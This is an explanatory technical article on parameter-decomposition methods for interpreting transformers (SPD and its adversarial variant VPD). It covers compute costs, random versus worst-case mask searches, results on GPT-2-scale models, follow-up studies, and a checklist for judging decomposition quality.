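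*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes experiments on a toy transformer and on GPT-2 small. The toy transformer has two layers with one attention head each and no neurons. The GPT-2 small decomposition used only two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. It located the relevant parts well enough to suppress a fact. The paper also reports a test of the suppression on 100 synthetic facts, done to check that it was not fitted to a single example.

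Masking subcomponents on only two sentences tests very little, because a subcomponent that can be removed on both can still be essential for nearly all other text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* also warns that when a decomposition covers only a small part of the model, training can add new computation to the unused components. The reconstruction loss would reward this as long as the output was correct.

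In later work, Bushnaq and co-workers (2026) decomposed a whole language model using masks chosen to do as much damage as possible, as well as random ones. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies a related method to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, with 442,368 components in total. In one attention head, removing a pair of those components suppressed the head's induction pattern.

### The cost of training a decomposition

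SPD takes far more compute than scoring components that already exist. In the one-layer network with two matrices, each training step runs the original network forwards once. It then runs a forward and a backward pass three times, once with both matrices masked and once with each matrix masked alone. Each step therefore takes about 10 units, and 30,000 steps take about 300,000. Ablating each of the 200 initial subcomponents directly would take 201 units.

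The layerwise loss takes more compute as the number of matrices grows. With 24 matrices, as in the 2026 language model, one step would take about 76 units. Bushnaq and colleagues reduced this to about 4 by merging the two reconstruction losses. For every position in the text, the merged loss picks a random number of matrices, from one to all of them, and masks only those.

The importance function now takes the larger share of the compute. The 2026 version replaces the tiny separate networks with one transformer that reads the activations entering all 24 matrices. Based on its stated dimensions, this transformer has roughly 540 million weights, about 19 times as many as the 28 million it helps to decompose. Running and training it takes roughly 24 units per step. The total over 400,000 steps is at least 11 million units, not counting the search for damaging masks.

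The same compute could be used to ablate 10,000 given components separately on about 1,100 batches. But once trained, SPD can identify which of its subcomponents are removable on a new input with only one pass through the original network and one through the importance function.

SPD is worth the computation when nobody knows what the components should be, and the subcomponents it finds can then be ablated and measured like any others. For a question about a particular set of heads or neurons, SPD requires a lot of unnecessary computation and does not return an effect size.

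## Testing random masks against worst-case masks

A low average loss over random masks can hide combinations that wreck the network, because with many subcomponents a random draw almost never produces them. Take 10,000 subcomponents that stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) marks as unimportant on some input. Half of them add 0.01 to a number that the network relies on and half subtract 0.01, so together they contribute nothing. Uniform masks scale each contribution separately, which leaves the sum with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

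√(10,000 × 0.01² / 12) ≈ 0.29.

Removing the 5,000 positive contributions and keeping the negative ones shifts the sum by 50, or 173 standard deviations. No feasible number of random draws would produce a shift close to that size. But an importance of 0 means that a subcomponent may be ablated in any combination with the others, so this combination is permitted too.

Random draws also miss the network that a researcher usually wants to study, the one with all of the unimportant material removed. That network is as untypical a draw as the harmful combination, because the average of 10,000 uniform mask values is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so every draw leaves about half of the unimportant material in place.

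### The redundant pair under a worst-case loss

A worst-case loss replaces the average over permitted masks with the maximum. In the redundant pair, the most harmful permitted masks are the lowest ones, g₁ and g₂. With a penalty of weight λ on the importances (p = 1) and a reconstruction loss of weight β, the total is

β(1 − s)² + λs, where s = g₁ + g₂.

This is lowest at s = 1 − λ/(2β), so both components' importances reach 0 only if λ is at least 2β. Under random masks, they reached 0 at λ = β/4, an eighth of that penalty. The last two columns show the loss with both masks at their lowest permitted values.

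| λ/β | Sum of importances, random masks | Sum of importances, worst-case masks | Loss, random masks | Loss, worst-case masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.995 | 0.05 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.0025 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A large enough penalty still breaks the decomposition, but a much wider range of penalties works. Using both losses, each with weight β/2, puts the threshold at 1.125β, halfway between the thresholds for each loss alone.

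### How VPD searches for harmful masks

Bushnaq and colleagues use both losses in this way in their April 2026 report on language models, and call the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Random masks had been enough for many toy models, but in larger models a search could find permitted masks whose reconstruction was worse than random.

VPD keeps SPD's formula for the mask, m = g + (1 − g)r, and changes how it picks r. It uses projected gradient ascent, which computes how the output error changes with each r, moves every r in the direction that increases the error, and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. A mask can never fall below the subcomponent's importance, so the search can only interfere with material that the decomposition has declared removable. Each training step works as follows:

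1. Run the original network on 64 texts of 512 tokens and compute every subcomponent's importance at every position.
2. Draw random masks for a random subset of the 24 weight matrices and measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original predictions.
3. Take the values of r left over from the previous batch and improve them with three ascent steps on the current one, again masking random subsets of matrices. The third step uses the gradient from the final loss calculation.
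4. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance function to reduce both divergences and the penalties.

Each subcomponent has its own r at each position of each of the 64 slots in the batch, about 1.3 billion values in all. These values carry over from batch to batch while the texts change. The ascent has a learning rate of 0.01, so an r typically moves by about 0.03 per batch and needs more than 30 batches to cross its range. The masks therefore have little time to adapt to any one text and mostly come to cause damage that recurs across texts. Reusing them also saves compute. If a masked pass takes as much compute as an ordinary one, three forward and backward passes take 9 units per step, or 3.6 million over the 400,000 training steps.

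For each matrix, VPD also adds a leftover component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of the subcomponents. Its importance is always 0, so the search may remove it, which would raise the loss if it contained necessary computation. During training, VPD lowers the exponent p in the importance penalty from 2 to 0.4. In the redundant pair, the penalty would first favour sharing the importance equally and later favour concentrating it in one component.

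VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important very often. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 at n positions in a batch and 0 elsewhere, this penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). One subcomponent that is important at 1,024 positions contributes 10,241, while two that are each important at 512 positions contribute 9,219 together. The penalty therefore favours splitting a subcomponent that serves two unrelated purposes, which the ordinary importance penalty does not.

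For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues discard the persistent masks, since training might have left them stuck where the search no longer finds real weaknesses. They start a new search on each batch, run it for more steps, and use one value of r per subcomponent for all texts in the batch.

### Results on the 67-million-parameter model

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 were still alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. About 205 had nonzero importance at a typical position. The table shows the model's loss on held-out text under different masks, without the leftover components. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

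| Masks | Validation loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents intact | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random, between g and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| 1 where g is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| 1 where g is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Equal to g | 2.99 | 9% |
| 1 where g is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8% |

Random masks look better than rounded ones mainly because they remove less. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 keeps half its strength on average under random masks and none under rounded masks. Training also directly reduces the loss under random masks but never uses rounded ones. The 2.94 under rounded masks is therefore a better measure of what the 205 or so subcomponents can do by themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they could have made the rounded results almost perfect by training on them, but good results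 would then have been weak evidence that the decomposition matched the original computation.

The worst-case results depend heavily on how long the search runs. This table gives the KL divergence from the original model on a batch of 128 texts.

| Search steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random masks on random subsets of matrices gave 0.24. Assigning equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of roughly 8, so after 160 steps the masked model is far worse than uniform guessing. It puts high probability on wrong tokens, even though the search has altered only parts of the model that the decomposition classes as unimportant. The divergence was still rising at 320 steps, and a search of this kind gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

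To isolate the effect of the worst-case loss, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition without it and kept every other setting the same. The worst-case loss greatly improved the results for small values of r, where the masks remove nearly all of the unimportant material. The averaging argument predicts this, since uniform draws almost never make thousands of r values small at once. The comparison rests on one control run, but it suggests that searching for worst-case masks improves performance when the unimportant parts are simply removed, as well as under contrived combinations.

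The choice of masks can greatly change an explanation, as in one case study by Bushnaq and colleagues. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547, and they looked for a small set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction. Fourteen were enough when they removed all the others, but the same 14 failed completely under worst-case masks. For the closely related prediction just after "u", a search that used both worst-case and random masks kept 162 subcomponents.

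They then removed layer 1 (counting from 0), the first attention layer that brings information about the opening bracket to the last position. In the original network, this lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In the larger set of subcomponents that worst-case masks had selected for this prediction, the probability fell to 0.021 when the masks on the remaining subcomponents were also worst-case. With masks equal to the importances, it stayed at about 1.000.

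Deleting thousands of parts at once changes a network so much that the few left can produce the right answer through a mechanism the intact network does not rely on. Bushnaq and colleagues consider it very unlikely that subnetworks found by earlier mask-learning methods would withstand worst-case masks. They infer this from how those methods work and have not tested the subnetworks. The same concern applies to any circuit tested only by ablating everything else at once.

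### How strict should the test be?

The case for a strict test starts from the fact that researchers study a network one input at a time and hope to combine the results into an account of the whole network. The spurious decomposition of a weight of 1 into 1 + 1 − 1, with one piece for each of two types of input, seems to explain every input correctly, because removing the pieces that are unimportant for that input always leaves a weight of 1.

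The explanations fail when combined, because keeping the pieces for both types gives a weight of 2, which is wrong for each. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same argument with a component invented for every input, which amounts to a lookup table of the training data. The remedy is to require the right output whichever unimportant components are kept. If the set S₁ explains one input and S₂ another, their union is S₁ plus some components that are unimportant on the first input. The union must therefore work on the first input and, by the same reasoning, on the second.

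Testing against every possible mask may be too strict, because real networks contain harmless noise. When a network stores more circuits than it has neurons, idle circuits interfere slightly with the active one. Their small contributions mostly cancel, so it seems reasonable to call them unimportant. But in the example with 10,000 contributions of ±0.01, an unrestricted search could remove all the positive ones and shift the sum by 50. The decomposition would then fail the test even though it describes the computation correctly in every ordinary sense.

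Sharing the masks across inputs is meant to separate noise from real defects. Suppose the sign of each contribution varies at random from one input to the next. A mask tuned to one input shifts the sum by 50 on that input, but typically by only 0.7 on any other. The best mask for shifting 128 inputs in the same direction shifts them by about 3.5 on average, and the best mask for a million inputs shifts them by about 0.04. If the signs are the same on every input, as in a systematic defect, a shared mask shifts all of them by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues would ideally share masks across the whole dataset, but that would take too much compute.

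Their evaluation shared the masks across 128 texts and still reached a divergence of 40.2, so noise specific to one text cannot easily explain the failure. Such noise may still explain part of it, because a transformer has many more places where noise can accumulate than a single sum does. Testing the harmful masks on new texts would help distinguish the two explanations, since masks that exploit chance patterns in one batch should do much less damage on others.

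The test is also stricter than necessary. A mechanism that needs a rank-two matrix consists of two subcomponents, and the search may remove one and keep the other. That combination is irrelevant to a researcher who would only remove the whole mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this matters in practice.

They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. As a practical standard, they propose that the decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform, on the inputs they care about. Someone who deletes a model's knowledge of biology, for example, needs its other abilities to remain intact, but is very unlikely to hit on a combination of ablations finely tuned to the noise on some unrelated input. Their current decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they expect that substantially better results are possible.

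This standard works well for editing, because one can test the edit itself. It is harder to apply to combining explanations, because nobody knows in advance which sets of components the combination will include. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for this use.

Outside readers have raised other concerns, including that the method depends on each component mattering on few tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding may be active on many. VPD can find some components that matter on most tokens. For example, one subcomponent in a query matrix and one in a key matrix together direct attention to recent tokens, and they are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. The objection still applies when several circuits are always active together, because the importances then provide no evidence about how to separate them.

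Learned masks may also pick out mechanisms that the network doesn't have, as can happen in circuit discovery. Testing every permitted combination would address much of this concern, but a search does so only to the extent that it is thorough. The results after 160 steps suggest that the three steps per batch used in training leave many combinations untested.

### Follow-up work

The closest follow-up, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), shares an author with the original and decomposes only the parts of a network that process chosen inputs. The method leaves everything else in leftover components, which it keeps intact on other text and applies worst-case masks to on the chosen inputs. With CSS code (which sets the appearance of web pages) as the target on the same four-layer model, it used about 7% of the original compute and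 produced 1,638 subcomponents, about 90 of them active at a time, with a worst-case divergence of 0.45.

That is lower than VPD's 0.83, but it applies to one kind of code instead of general text. Worst-case figures are also only comparable if the searches use the same number and size of steps. A network made of only these subcomponents had a divergence of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested.

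Vigouroux and Sharkey also provide good evidence that reconstruction on the chosen inputs is too weak a test. In a 12-layer model, they decomposed the completions "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". A naive version trained on those two prompts alone reproduced both predictions, but ablating its subcomponents badly damaged predictions on other text. With the full method, ablating the subcomponents specific to either completion erased that completion and left other predictions almost unchanged (a divergence below 0.01).

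They could also exchange the two completions by swapping the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents. This is a more independent test than another ablation because training had not optimised for it. They warn that redundancy remains a problem because if some of the mechanisms can reproduce the behaviour, the decomposition may lose the rest, just as it may give one member of the redundant pair an importance of 0.

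The least favourable results come from *Weights Read and Write Features*, which compared VPD with its own method on one weight matrix in each of three models. A language model had to pick out one intruder placed among four examples on which a component was active. For Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with the paper's components and 20% with VPD's, which is the rate for guessing. VPD's components also overlapped much more in the tokens on which they were active (0.44 against 0.03). Adding a loss on the matrix's own output improved VPD, but it still did worse than the paper's method. Adding VPD's ablation losses to the paper's method had mixed or negative effects, so the method leaves them out.

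These results give reason for caution about scaling VPD to larger models. They are weaker evidence on whether worst-case masks are useful, because a component can be active on a recognisable set of inputs and still fail when other components change. The lookup table, for example, would do well on the intruder test if similar inputs shared a component. VPD's components were also competitive with other methods' on this kind of test in the four-layer model, for which its developers had tuned it.

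Evidence from editing is mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues manually edited one subcomponent so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, it still did better than the manual edit on nearby text, though not on text in general. In a hackathon project, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, results improved when training was limited to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. This result is a useful sanity check, but the project is too informal to establish that the components match the model's own mechanisms.

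### How to judge a masked decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues treat the worst-case divergence and the number of active subcomponents as the most important measures. The following procedure builds on their advice and adds a check on new texts:

1. Set every mask to 1 and leave out the leftover components. The loss should be almost the same as the original network's, as with 2.72 against 2.71.
2. Count the active subcomponents per input and compare them with the ranks of the matrices. VPD's 205 come to about 9 per matrix, where the rank can be as high as 768.
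3. Measure the loss under random masks and again with all unimportant subcomponents removed.
4. Run a new worst-case search with masks shared across the batch. Report the number of steps and the step size, and repeat with more steps. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the product of the two near 2. Twenty steps take about 60 units of compute per batch.
5. Apply the masks from step 4 to texts that the search did not use.
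6. Repeat the decomposition with more subcomponents and with another random starting point.
7. Ablate or edit a few subcomponents on their own and compare the result with what their descriptions predict.

Step 6 gave mixed results for VPD. When the number of available subcomponents varied from half to four times the standard number, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders, which imitate a layer with a wider network of rarely active units, used more units whenever more were available. But the directions that VPD found in different runs had an average best-match cosine similarity of only about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training and 0.81 for transcoders trained layer by layer. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

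Several patterns point to specific failures:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Low loss with unimportant parts removed, high loss under worst-case masks | Components that work only in one exact combination |
| Low worst-case loss in training, much higher loss in a new search on the same matrices | The training search has become stuck |
| Harmful masks also damage new texts | A systematic defect |
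| Harmful masks damage only the batch used to find them | Tuning to noise |
| The number of components in use grows with the number available | Splitting one mechanism into narrow copies |
| Many components active on every input | Importance penalty too small |
| Few active components and poor reconstruction | Importance penalty too large |
| One component active in two unrelated contexts | Frequency penalty too small |
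| Removing a part harms the original network but not the proposed circuit | The circuit uses a different route to the answer |

The total training loss is a poor measure of any of these, because about 24 of the 24.62 at VPD's final step came from the term that keeps the subcomponents summing to the original weights.
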